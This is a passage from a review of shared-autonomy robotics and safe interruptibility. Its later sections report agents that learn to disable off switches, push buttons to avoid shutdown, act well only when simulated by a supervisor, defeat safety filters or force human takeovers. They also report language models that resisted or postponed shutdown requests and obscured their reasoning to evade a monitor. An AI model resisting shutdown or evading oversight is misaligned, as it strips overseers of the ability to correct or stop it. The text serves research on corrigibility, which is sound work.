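θ_d = arctan2(|executed × commanded|, executed · commanded)

The angle between the commanded and actual movement is 0° if the arm moves exactly as commanded and 180° if it moves the opposite way. Suppose the user pushes towards the cup and the agent heads for the bowl, 20° to the side, at the same speed. The angle is then about 5° when the agent's weight α is 0.25, 10° at 0.5 and 15° at 0.75. The measure is based on the comparator model, a theory that people feel in control of an action when its outcome matches what they expected. In the study, large angles went with low ratings, though the paper shows this in a plot and gives no correlation.

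The disagreement angle suits this arm because the user and the agent could disagree only about direction. Under ordinary linear blending, the angle would not measure lost speed. For example, if the user pushes directly against the agent at α = 0.4, the arm moves at only a fifth of full speed, but the angle is zero because the arm still moves in the user's direction.

Help can increase people's sense of control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) assigned 30 people to three groups of ten, who controlled a two-armed robot. The first group had no help. In the second, the software temporarily took over one arm when the geometry of the task called for it. In the third, it did so when sensors suggested that the operator was frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. The groups rated their overall control at 5.8, 6.5 and 7.4 out of 10, respectively. One possible reason for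 the higher ratings with help is that the software completed a reach and then handed the arm back, instead of adjusting every command.

This is weak evidence, because each group had different people and Liang and colleagues report no significance tests for the ratings. The software's estimate of the operator's state was right only 26% of the time, so the result is hard to attribute to well-timed help. The ratings also did not match performance. The group with sensor-triggered help completed the smallest share of the hardest task, 40% compared with 53% for the unaided group, yet it rated its own mastery of the tasks at 8.4, while the unaided group rated its own at 6.1.

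### How people adapt to the robot

Software that infers a user's goal from joystick input usually assumes that people steer the same way with help as without it. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this assumption.

In the first, 24 people used the arrow keys to guide a very fast spiked ball into drifting bubbles. They played once with direct control, once with equal blending and once at α = 1, where the keys affected only the software's estimate of which bubble they wanted. They popped more bubbles as the help increased. With equal blending, many stopped aiming precisely and steered towards groups of bubbles, leaving the fine movement to the software. At α = 1, 18 of the 24 described following the ball's lead, ten pressed keys more or less at random and eight did as little as possible. The recorded key presses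 were consistent with these changes, since players changed direction most under direct control and least at α = 1.

People put less care into their commands as the agent takes over more. This matters for any rule that relies on a goal estimate, because the agent infers the goal from those commands. Dragan and Srinivasa had already noticed this in 2012. Their software identified the right object for more of the time when its help was timid, because users moved less precisely when it was aggressive.

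The second experiment comes close to the case of the cup and the bowl. Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups filled with sweets. The "assistance" knew nothing about the cups and pulled the arm towards arbitrary points around them. Thirty people made eight attempts each. In the first four, at α = 0.5, they succeeded 35% of the time. The researchers then adjusted the difficulty for each person:

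| Successes in the first four attempts | People | Next four attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | α = 0.2, half speed | 95% |
| 2 | 9 | α = 0.5, same speed | 44% |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | α = 0.8, 1.5 times the speed | 50% |

Every participant succeeded at least once. Even at α = 0.8, where a user cannot simply push the arm back, the five most skilled people got the cup half the time. Several participants said they found positions where the arm hovered steadily over a cup and started the descent from there. Such positions presumably exist because each push also changed the software's estimate of the goal, and therefore the direction in which it pulled the arm.

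Aronson and Short conclude that people learned how the assistance behaved and compensated for it. Success rose slightly with practice, by 0.3 successes per person between the earlier and later attempts in each set of four. But people would probably also have improved at steering an arm without assistance, and the experiment did not include that comparison. So the participants' own descriptions are better evidence of deliberate adaptation than the success rates.

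When users adapt to the agent, their commands can mislead the software. Suppose the agent pulls towards the bowl at α = 0.5 and the user has learned to correct for this. To move the arm straight to the cup, the user must aim 20° off the cup, on the side away from the bowl. If a jug stands in that direction, the commands look exactly like those of a user who wants the jug. One participant at first moved the joystick just to see how the arm responded, and such movements aren't evidence of any goal.

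Aronson and Short cite work by Nikolaidis and colleagues in which the robot's software models how willing the user is to adapt, so that the two can settle on a joint strategy. This could help a user who has overlooked a better way to do the task, but it could also lead a robot to persist against a correction because it predicts that the user will give way.

### How much help people choose

A preference for control over performance appeared in an early study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010). For three weeks, ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves. One group clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. The other group directed the gripper's movements themselves. The automatic mode was faster and took fewer commands, but the manual group rated the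 arm's effect on their lives slightly higher, at 2.19 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 2.00 for the automatic group.

That difference is less than a third of the standard deviation in the automatic group, and nobody tried both modes, so it is weak evidence of a preference. Needing more clicks was strongly correlated with lower satisfaction in the automatic group (r = −0.90), but only weakly in the manual group (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues infer that people forgive their own poor performance more readily than the machine's.

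Dragan and Srinivasa tried to explain why people preferred autonomy in some studies and control in others. Eight students used timid and aggressive help from a robot to grasp an object, on easy and hard tasks, with the robot's prediction either right or wrong. Every user was faster with aggressive help when the task was hard and the prediction right, but timid help was faster when the prediction was wrong. They estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. Preferences largely followed speed (r = 0.66), but opinions split on easy tasks with a correct prediction, where some users chose the slightly slower timid help because they felt more in control.

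On this account, people want autonomy when a task is hard, but their preferences vary when it is easy. This fits many of the findings but not all. Dragan and Srinivasa class the tasks of Kim and colleagues as easy and say the two modes took similar time on them, but the 2010 report describes the automatic mode as faster.

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let users choose how much a robotic arm helped them. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, steered the arm towards a mug, a box or a bowl. They first tried teleoperation and three preset levels of help. Then they asked in plain words for changes, such as "more" or "a little less", and an operator adjusted the arbitration rule until the user was satisfied. Each person did this for two tasks, for a total of 34 rounds.

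In seven rounds, participants were slower with their chosen setting than with the maximum help they had already tried. In 14 rounds, they had to switch more often between the joystick's modes, each of which controls only some of the arm's movements. Some people therefore gave up performance, but in most rounds their choice did not slow them down. Between the two tasks, uninjured participants reduced the help and did worse, while those with injuries increased it and did better.

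In the second part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial that set α directly. Each person grasped a bottle and a golf ball several times, for a total of 192 grasps across all participants. The dial started at 0.5 each time, and the average α stayed at or near that value in 53.6% of grasps. It was close to 1 in 20.3% of grasps and 0 in 4.7%. Participants didn't change the dial at all during two thirds of the grasps. A change has to be between 0.1 and 0.2 before people notice it, and participants changed the dial by that much in only 15.6% of grasps.

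The starting position probably influenced these choices, as the researchers acknowledge, and working a dial while steering takes effort. Still, people chose almost complete autonomy about four times as often as no autonomy. The same group had reported a much weaker sense of agency at high α, so either they did not mind the loss much, or being able to adjust the dial partly made up for it.

Javdani and colleagues found that users reached their goals faster and with less input under hindsight optimization than with a system that waits for a clear prediction before assisting. Yet Gopinath and colleagues list the first version of that work among the cases in which assistance left users less satisfied. According to Collier and colleagues, a study of robot-assisted feeding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people with mobility impairments tended to prefer modes that took more effort but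 left them more control. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared shared control of a telepresence robot with manual switching between control modes. It found no significant difference in performance or workload, even when participants had a second mental task. Those who preferred switching often said it gave them more control.

### Small groups and short sessions

The studies by Kim, Gopinath, Zhou and their colleagues included a total of 15 people with spinal cord injuries. Most other participants were young and able-bodied, and many were students. The opposite adjustments in Gopinath and colleagues' study suggest that these groups may want different things. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020), a pilot study with eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without, also found that the groups operated the arm differently and differed in how difficult they found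 the tasks. Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results to people with disabilities, whose sense of agency may differ.

The sessions were also short. The bubble game took about 15 minutes and the game with the cups about ten. Gopinath and colleagues' sessions lasted up to an hour and a half. Kim and colleagues saw their participants over three weeks, but only for an hour or two each week. Someone who uses an arm every day may come to trust it, grow tired of steering, or lose the ability to manage without it. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) raise this last concern in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, though their study shows that shared control can also teach. Among 50 people in a driving simulator, those whom the system coached on selected skills improved more than those who practised alone.

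Short sessions probably bias results against assistance, because a study that ends after an hour includes all the effort of learning how the assistance behaves and little of the later benefit. In Liang and colleagues' first task, average mental workload was 4.3 out of 10 without assistance and about 6 with it. The researchers attribute the difference to this learning effort.

### Misjudgement or a wish for control

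If the user of the arm turns the help down and takes ten seconds longer to reach the cup, they may have misjudged the help, in which case better information would change their mind. Or they may want to reach the cup themselves, even if it takes longer.

People do misjudge help. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users followed an aggressive robot without realizing they were not in control. In the study by Liu and colleagues described earlier, people watching ordinary assistance could not tell which of two targets the robot had inferred. A user who cannot tell what the arm is about to do has good reason to keep hold of the joystick, even if the arm would have gone to the right place. Users may also not notice small losses of speed. Neither Gopinath and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report showing people their times and success rates before asking what they preferred. Asking people what they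 prefer, showing them these figures, and then asking again would be a simple way to separate the two explanations.

But some people decline help that they recognize is good, and misjudgement does not explain their choice. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users who liked having control conceded that the aggressive mode was more helpful. In Kim and colleagues' exit interviews, users said that they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but were satisfied with being in charge. The man with quadriplegia rated two kinds of help as less work than teleoperation in simulation and still ranked teleoperation first. These are few people, but their responses make it unlikely that the wish for control is only a mistake. People seem less willing to keep control when it takes more time or effort, which may be why Gopinath and colleagues' injured participants, for whom steering was slower, asked for more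 help the second time.

What people control also matters. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked participants to rate robots with four levels of autonomy and rank them for household tasks. For risky tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they had a significantly stronger preference for robots that put the user's control first. Their sense of agency depended both on whether the robot acted autonomously and on whether a third party was involved in programming or operating it. A robot that users had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of agency, even though it then acted on its own. If the same is true of a robot arm, a user who can set its goal to "cup" may feel in control of a movement that the agent carries out by itself.

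## Why some learning rules produce agents that work around overrides

People who share control with an agent learn how it behaves and steer accordingly, and an agent that keeps learning while they correct it can adapt to them too. Suppose a user presses a stop button half the time when a robot arm reaches for a bowl. The arm might learn to leave the bowl alone, or it might learn to push the button out of the user's reach before reaching for the bowl. Which it learns depends largely on its learning rule, and sometimes on a single term in that rule.

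*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The staff intervene only to keep the robot dry, but they also change its task by lowering the average reward per outdoor attempt from 1 to 0.5. Sorting now earns more, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors.

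Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually chooses the actions that would be best with no further interruptions, however often people interrupted it during learning.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table with a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. After each step they move the entry for the action just taken a little way towards a new estimate:

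Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · (new estimate)

Here η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The algorithms differ only in the estimate:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

When an operator overrides an agent's next action, Sarsa uses the operator's action in its estimate, so any reward lost because of the override lowers the estimated value of the actions that led up to it. Q-learning uses the best available action in its estimate, regardless of the override.

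Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent can earn 0.9 at every step without being interrupted, for a discounted total of 1.8. Another route would earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but it passes through a state where the operator interrupts the agent at least half the time. The agent earns nothing for a step when it is interrupted there, which reduces the route's expected total to at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to take the 0.9 a step, which avoids the operator.

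A small change repairs Sarsa. When the operator intervenes, the modified algorithm computes its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealized agent, which can learn any deterministic computable environment but cannot run on a real computer, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. They present this result as a counterexample to the argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

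### Proposed and executed policies

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other kinds of override and other algorithms. The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and the discount factor γ, and it assumes that the environment receives whatever action the policy selects. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action Markov decision process adds one function:

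P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π

The policy π proposes actions, and the function P_A determines the executed policy. P_A depends on the whole of π, not just on the action proposed at that moment, so it can describe a supervisor who blocks an action because of what the policy would do elsewhere. It can also describe a supervisor who tries to read the network's activations and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied, as well as worn motors and physical damage. P_A also covers an edit to an internal state if the edit changes which actions the agent carries out.

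An agent can escape modification in two ways. It can change its environment, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Or it can change its policy to avoid triggering the modification, for example by making its network look harmless to whoever inspects it. Langlois and Everitt mention earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

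### Four objectives

Reinforcement learning algorithms pursue different objectives, which lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary Markov decision process but to different behaviour once someone modifies the agent's actions. As an illustration, suppose that a task gives a reward of 10, that an override ends the task with no reward half the time, and that the agent can disable the override beforehand for a penalty of 1, with no discounting (γ = 1).

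**Reward maximization** means choosing the policy that earns the most reward in practice. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and favouring those that score well. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the modified process, which is true by definition. The agent compares a reward of 9 for disabling the override with 5 for going ahead, so it disables the override. It has an incentive to change both its environment and its policy.

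**Bellman optimality** is the objective of Q-learning. It requires each action's value to equal its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and it requires the policy to choose the action with the highest value. The second proposition is that the solution is the optimal policy for the process without any modification. This follows because P_A does not appear in the equations. The agent has neither incentive, so it compares 9 with 10 and leaves the override alone.

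**Virtual policy value** replaces the best next action with one drawn from the agent's own policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's repaired Sarsa. P_A is again absent, and a policy that always picks the best action by its own values is optimal for the unmodified process. The third proposition therefore gives the same result as the second, and the agent again compares 9 with 10.

**Empirical policy value**, the objective of ordinary Sarsa, uses the next action actually executed. For any given policy, the resulting values are those of the executed policy (the fourth proposition), so they correctly include the effect of later overrides. But the agent then picks the action with the highest value as if that action were certain to be carried out, ignoring any override of the present action. It compares 9 with 5 and disables the override, but it has no incentive to disguise its policy. These equations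 may also have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's example, the supervisor replaces an action only when the policy is certain to choose it, and whatever policy the agent adopts, its own values favour a different one.

| Objective | Algorithm | Disable or go ahead | Incentive to change the environment | Incentive to change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | 9 or 5: disables | Yes | Yes |
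| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | 9 or 10: goes ahead | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Repaired Sarsa | 9 or 10: goes ahead | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Ordinary Sarsa | 9 or 5: disables | Yes | No |

With these numbers, a reward maximizer disables the override whenever the override would stop more than one attempt in ten. The Q-learning agent estimates a reward of 10 but earns 5 on average, because it calculates its estimate as if overrides never happened. A developer who compared the two agents by reward alone would choose the reward maximizer, which disables the override.

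The Q-learning agent also leaves the override alone only out of indifference. If disabling the override didn't reduce the agent's reward, both options would be worth 10 and the agent might do either. If the button lay on a slightly shorter route, the agent would press it. Because the agent learns nothing from interventions, an arm trained this way would move toward the bowl again after every stop.

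### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in two small grid worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017). In Off-Switch, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal. Its path leads through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the end of the episode. The agent can prevent this by first detouring to a button, but the desired behaviour is to ignore the button. In the original scoring, the goal is worth 50 and every step costs 1, so an interrupted episode of 100 steps ends at −100.

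In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and its goal. The agent gets a small reward for drinking it, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of its actions. In Langlois and Everitt's version, these moves tend to lead away from the goal. The desired behaviour is to walk around the bottle.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
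| Repaired Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm got one task right and the other wrong. In both tasks, an early choice determines whether something will replace the agent's later actions. An algorithm that takes such replacements into account correctly avoids the whisky but also avoids the off switch, while one that ignores them accepts both. The mathematics does not distinguish the operator's legitimate intervention from the damage done by the whisky.

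In a third test, where a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it act, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and differently outside it.

The difference depends on whether the executed action enters the estimate of future value. Leike and colleagues had attributed it to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. That explanation doesn't fit the results, because the repaired Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

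### What the proofs assume

A designer can get the desired behavior in both grid worlds by controlling which action the software logs. Q-learning ignores an override only if the log records the executed action. In the example, when the operator replaces "go on" with "stop", the software must enter the resulting zero under "stop". If it enters the zero under "go on", the value of going on falls to 5 and Q-learning disables the override too. Langlois and Everitt point out that logging the proposed action can be useful. If the software does this after the agent has drunk the whisky, Q-learning treats the random moves as a fact about the world and learns to avoid the bottle. The method works only if the modification depends on what the policy proposes in the current state, so it does not cover a supervisor who judges the policy as a whole.

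On a real arm, it is easy to log the wrong action. If an emergency stop cuts power to the motors, the policy's record shows that it commanded a movement towards the bowl and that nothing happened. The original Off-Switch world works the same way, because the interruption holds the agent in place whatever it does. Leike and colleagues note that the guarantee for Q-learning applies when the operator instead overrides the action. With linear blending, the arm executes a mixture of the user's and agent's actions that neither of them chose, and the software would have to log that mixture.

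The proofs also require the agent to take every action in every situation infinitely often. If an operator always stops the arm near a child's hand, the agent never gets to continue there, and its estimate of the value of continuing stops changing. Orseau and Armstrong solve this by letting the agent occasionally ignore the stop signal while it learns. One schedule they prove sufficient lets it do so with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a situation, where c is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. With c = 1, this probability is 10% on the hundredth visit and 1% on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c lowers it, but never to zero. Ignoring even a few stop signals may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for an arm that handles boiling water.

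Finally, the proofs cover algorithms that keep their estimates in a table. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so what it learns from a stop in one place can change its estimates in another. Leike and colleagues trained two agents with neural networks, one using a variant of Q-learning, and report that neither performed well on the group of problems that includes Off-Switch. This does not contradict the theorem, because the interruption in Off-Switch held the agent in place. The proofs also concern one agent learning alone. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents, where interrupting one can also change what the others learn.

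### Policy gradients and large models

Developers usually train large language models, and many robot policies, with policy-gradient methods. These adjust the network's weights directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Less is known about how overrides affect these methods. Leike and colleagues say that policy gradient, like Sarsa, is not safely interruptible without modification. They cite Orseau and Armstrong, who write in their conclusion that it is unclear whether all policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

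Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, in one experiment. The agent chose among three levers worth 1, 0 and −1, and the modification made a lever less likely to be executed the more the policy favoured it. Q-learning kept proposing the best lever and earned −0.46 per turn. The evolution strategy learned to propose mostly the worst lever and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the best and middle levers and earned −0.54. It neither ignored the modification, as Q-learning did, nor exploited it, as the evolution strategy did. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

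In the example of the disabled override, going ahead is followed by a reward of 5 on average and disabling the override by a reward of 9. REINFORCE credits an action with the reward that actually follows it, so it should learn to disable the override there.

An experiment in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used actor-critic agents, which combine a policy gradient with a learned estimate of future reward, in a grid world where a button disabled the operator's shutdown signal. In the paper's 2025 version, when the agents could not refuse the signal and faced no other threat of shutdown, 51 of the 64 trained agents learned to press the button first.

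There is evidence about how language models respond to overrides, but little about why they respond that way. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of coding and computer work and tested how seven models responded. The models had a tool for checking that the request was genuine. Over 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. In the recorded developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had verified the request.

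Some of these failures seem to occur because a task is unfinished. Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request, then asked to postpone the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its completed fix. Doubt about who was asking also mattered. Without the tool for verifying requests, Claude Fable 5's rate of failing to stop on command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model stops when told to. They did not test whether it would make an effort beforehand to prevent the request from arriving. They also did not compare learning rules, so their results cannot show that policy gradients caused the failures.

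### Deference through uncertainty about the goal

Another approach gives the agent a goal that correction helps it achieve. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the arm puts the probability that the user wants the bowl at 84%, and that fetching the right object is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. Acting at once is worth

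0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 10 = 6.8

If the arm waits and the user stops it exactly when it is wrong, it gains 10 in 84% of cases and loses nothing in the rest, so waiting is worth 8.4. The arm does better by 1.6 if it lets the user keep control of the off switch, and this advantage comes entirely from its uncertainty. If it were certain about the bowl, the two options would be worth the same.

The argument depends on how often the arm expects the user to be wrong. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 8.4 − 10e, which beats acting only when e is below 16%. With these payoffs, a robot that believes it is right with probability p (at least one half) defers only if it expects the user to err with probability below 1 − p. An arm that is 99% sure therefore ignores any user it expects to be wrong more than 1% of the time. Carey and Everitt cite work showing that such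 agents may disregard people who are less than fully rational, and may also disregard people when the agents' own initial beliefs are inaccurate.

Inaccurate beliefs are the more serious problem, because they are one of the main things an operator needs to correct. If the arm's software has no cup on its list of possible goals, it will interpret every push towards the cup as a clumsy push towards something else. A well-calibrated robot can reasonably defer less as it learns what people want, since an assistant that asked permission for every small movement would be useless. But mistaken certainty reduces deference as much as justified certainty does, so the protection is weakest when the robot is confidently wrong.

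The game also consists of a single decision. Over a longer session, an arm told to switch off might expect to do more good by staying on and trying another object. The user would need a separate "wait" command, so that "off" would be used only to shut the arm down.

### Making a goal corrigible

Designers can also make corrigibility, or openness to correction, a requirement in its own right. Carey and Everitt's version for shutdown consists of the obedience, vigilance and caution described earlier. They define obedience as

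P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

where H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means that the agent has shut down, and "do" means that someone sets the request by hand. The definition therefore covers requests the human would never normally make. It also covers any helpers the agent has created, which must shut down too.

Carey and Everitt contrast this with an agent that stops whenever stopping is better for the human, whether or not anyone asks. Agents with uncertain goals aim to meet this standard. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user requests, but still shuts down exactly when the conversation is bad for the user. The chatbot meets the standard but completely fails a user who wants to be obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together keep an agent from obstructing people whose preferences change, as long as the change does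 not make those people less vigilant.

None of the methods Carey and Everitt examined guarantees all this without strong assumptions. Utility indifference gives the agent extra reward when someone shuts it down, to make up for what it loses. In the example with the override, a reward of 10 on interruption makes going ahead worth 10 either way, so the agent no longer gains by disabling the override. But the agent also does not prepare for shutdown, and it may create helpers that refuse to stop. A refinement called causal indifference fixes this but gives the agent no reason to keep the human informed. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm imposes their three requirements as constraints, but applying it directly would require knowing the human's true preferences. A designer who knew those preferences could build an agent that pursued them and needed much less correction.

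Researchers also disagree about whether an agent should be neutral about shutdown. In Elliott Thornley's statement of the problem, the agent should try neither to prevent nor to cause a press of the shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. Just rewarding an agent for accepting shutdown is riskier, since it can give the agent a reason to provoke interventions.

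Hudson's corrigibility transformation, first published in 2025, is meant to keep agents from either resisting corrections or provoking them. It turns an existing goal into a new one in three steps. The designer first lets the agent refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent corrections. The software then estimates each action's value under the original goal, assuming the agent refuses all corrections during that action. Finally, it gives the agent that value as immediate reward, whether or not the agent refuses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting corrections. The agent's discount factor is 0, so it has no future reward to protect.

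| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and refuse the override | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and accept it | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable it first and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable it first and accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

The agent's best choice is now to accept the override. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include its own survival as an end in itself, and that the agent performs as well as before until the first correction. The proof of equal performance assumes that the rest of the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal.

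In the grid world with the shutdown button, 59 of 64 agents trained this way accepted shutdown and none pressed the button. With standard training, 5 of 64 accepted shutdown. The operator's signal arrived only 90% of the time, so 59 is about as many as possible. Hudson also reports that applying the idea to language models through the prompt alone greatly reduced how often they obscured their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. This result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test what a model would learn from training on the transformed reward.

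The transformation covers only corrections sent through channels the designer has designated, so a user who grabs the arm's gripper may get no protection. Like Q-learning, it doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking corrections when the agent loses nothing by doing so. Vigilance and caution have to come from the original goal. The designer also has to give the machine a working way to refuse, then rely on training to ensure that the agent never uses it.

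## Agents that come to rely on being overridden

An agent has a reason to escape overrides if they reduce its reward, and to bring them about if they improve its results. For example, if the user of a robot arm steadies every cup that is about to tip, an arm that learns only from the outcome has no reason to hold cups carefully, because they never spill. When the user stops helping, cups spill, so the arm fails the last condition for a meaningful edit, which is that the agent still works without edits.

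### Driving towards the edge of the road

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a simulated car to reach a destination without hitting traffic, cones or warning triangles. A person watched with their hands on a steering wheel and could take over at any moment by pressing a paddle. The simulator gave the car no reward during training, so it could learn good driving only from the person's interventions.

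When the person takes over, the software raises the value Q of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the agent proposed. It then passes these values back to earlier situations, so actions that lead to well-driven stretches of road also gain value.

But the agent did not drive those stretches alone. The probability that the car carries out an action a is

P(agent proposes a and the person accepts it) + P(person rejects the agent's proposal) × P(person chooses a)

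The values describe how the agent and the person drive together. Near the edge of the road, the two drive well because the person steers the car back. Li and colleagues warn that the agent can exploit this by heading for the edge to force the person to take over. When they trained a car without their remedy, it drove straight towards the boundary, and it completed none of its trips in tests without a person.

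The repaired version of Sarsa, which keeps an agent from learning to avoid interruptions, would not have helped. Li and colleagues' software already computes its estimates with the agent's own next action, as that repair requires. But the high values come mainly from the takeovers rather than from a task reward.

### Charging for takeovers

Li and colleagues' remedy charges the agent for causing a takeover. The charge depends on how much the agent's action differed from the person's:

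C = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two actions, each written as a list of numbers for steering and speed. C is 0 when the commands point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when the agent steers left and the person steers equally hard to the right. The cosine does not depend on the size of a command, so an agent that brakes far too gently is not penalized if the person's only correction is to brake harder.

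Li and colleagues penalize the agent only at the first step of a takeover, because they reason that the action at that step is the one the person objected to. Penalizing every step would also make the total penalty depend on how long the person kept control.

The cost has its own value function, separate from Q:

Q_int(s, a) = C + γ · (expected Q_int of the agent's next action)

Q_int predicts the penalties for future takeovers. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover 20 steps later still receives 82% of that takeover's penalty. The agent learns to prefer actions with a high Q − Q_int, and a bonus for varied behaviour encourages it to explore whatever the person allows.

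Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) used the same mechanism in *HAIM-DRL* and added a second penalty, for disrupting the traffic behind the car. Both teams also trained cars with parts of the method removed or changed, then tested them in unfamiliar scenes with no human at the wheel.

| Training | Trips completed, Li and colleagues | Trips completed, HAIM-DRL |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83% | 85% |
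| No cost for takeovers | 0% | 2% |
| Same cost for every takeover | 0% | 2% |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 39.7% | 39.7% |

Without a penalty for takeovers, the cars in both studies headed for the boundary. With the same penalty for every takeover, they learned to stay parked where they started. The differences are large, but each altered version ran only once, with one human driver. The two studies' results are also unusually similar for single runs with different drivers, so it is hard to know how much independent evidence the second study adds.

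With the full method, the car in Li and colleagues' study did need less help as training went on. The person drove for 28% of the training steps overall (8,316 of 30,000). The car also picked up some of the person's habits. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, and the trained car drove slowly and gave way often at junctions.

### How high the cost should be

A penalty for takeovers has to exceed what the agent gains by forcing them. In an invented example, an agent on an easy road gets a reward of 7 for a trip if it drives itself and 10 if it forces an expert to take over. Without a penalty, it gains 3 by forcing the takeover. A penalty of 2 still leaves it a gain of 1, but with any penalty above 3 it does better to drive itself.

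Suppose the route includes a busy roundabout that the agent cannot yet handle. If it enters, the expert takes over and the trip earns 10 minus the cost. If it stops before the roundabout, it earns 2 for the distance covered. At a cost of 4, entering earns 6, so the agent goes in, but at a cost of 9, entering earns only 1, so it stops. It has avoided an override that it needed, and it doesn't learn to handle the roundabout because it never sees the expert do it. With these numbers, the cost has to lie between 3 and 8.

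Penalties also add up. If a beginner agent needs three takeovers on one trip, at a penalty of 4 each, it earns −2 for the trip and would do better to stay parked and earn 0.

Scaling the penalty by disagreement makes it easier to set correctly. Suppose the penalty is 4 × C. An agent that steers off the road while the expert steers back loses 8 and keeps 2, much less than the 7 it could get by driving itself. An agent that enters the roundabout with a command 30° from the expert's loses 0.54 and keeps 9.46, and after three such takeovers it still keeps about 8.4.

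Li and colleagues attribute the parked car mainly to timing. People react late, so a takeover may begin just as the agent is correcting its own mistake. A constant penalty then discourages the correction, whereas the scaled penalty hardly does, because the person is making the same correction.

*Q-OIL* (2026) suggests that this problem is common. In its data on real interventions, the agent's actions were about as close in quality to the best available ones when people took over as when they did not. People took over after a period of stalled or reversed progress, so the action at the first step may have little to do with their decision. The cost can still reach the earlier actions through Q_int, but it is discounted for every step in between.

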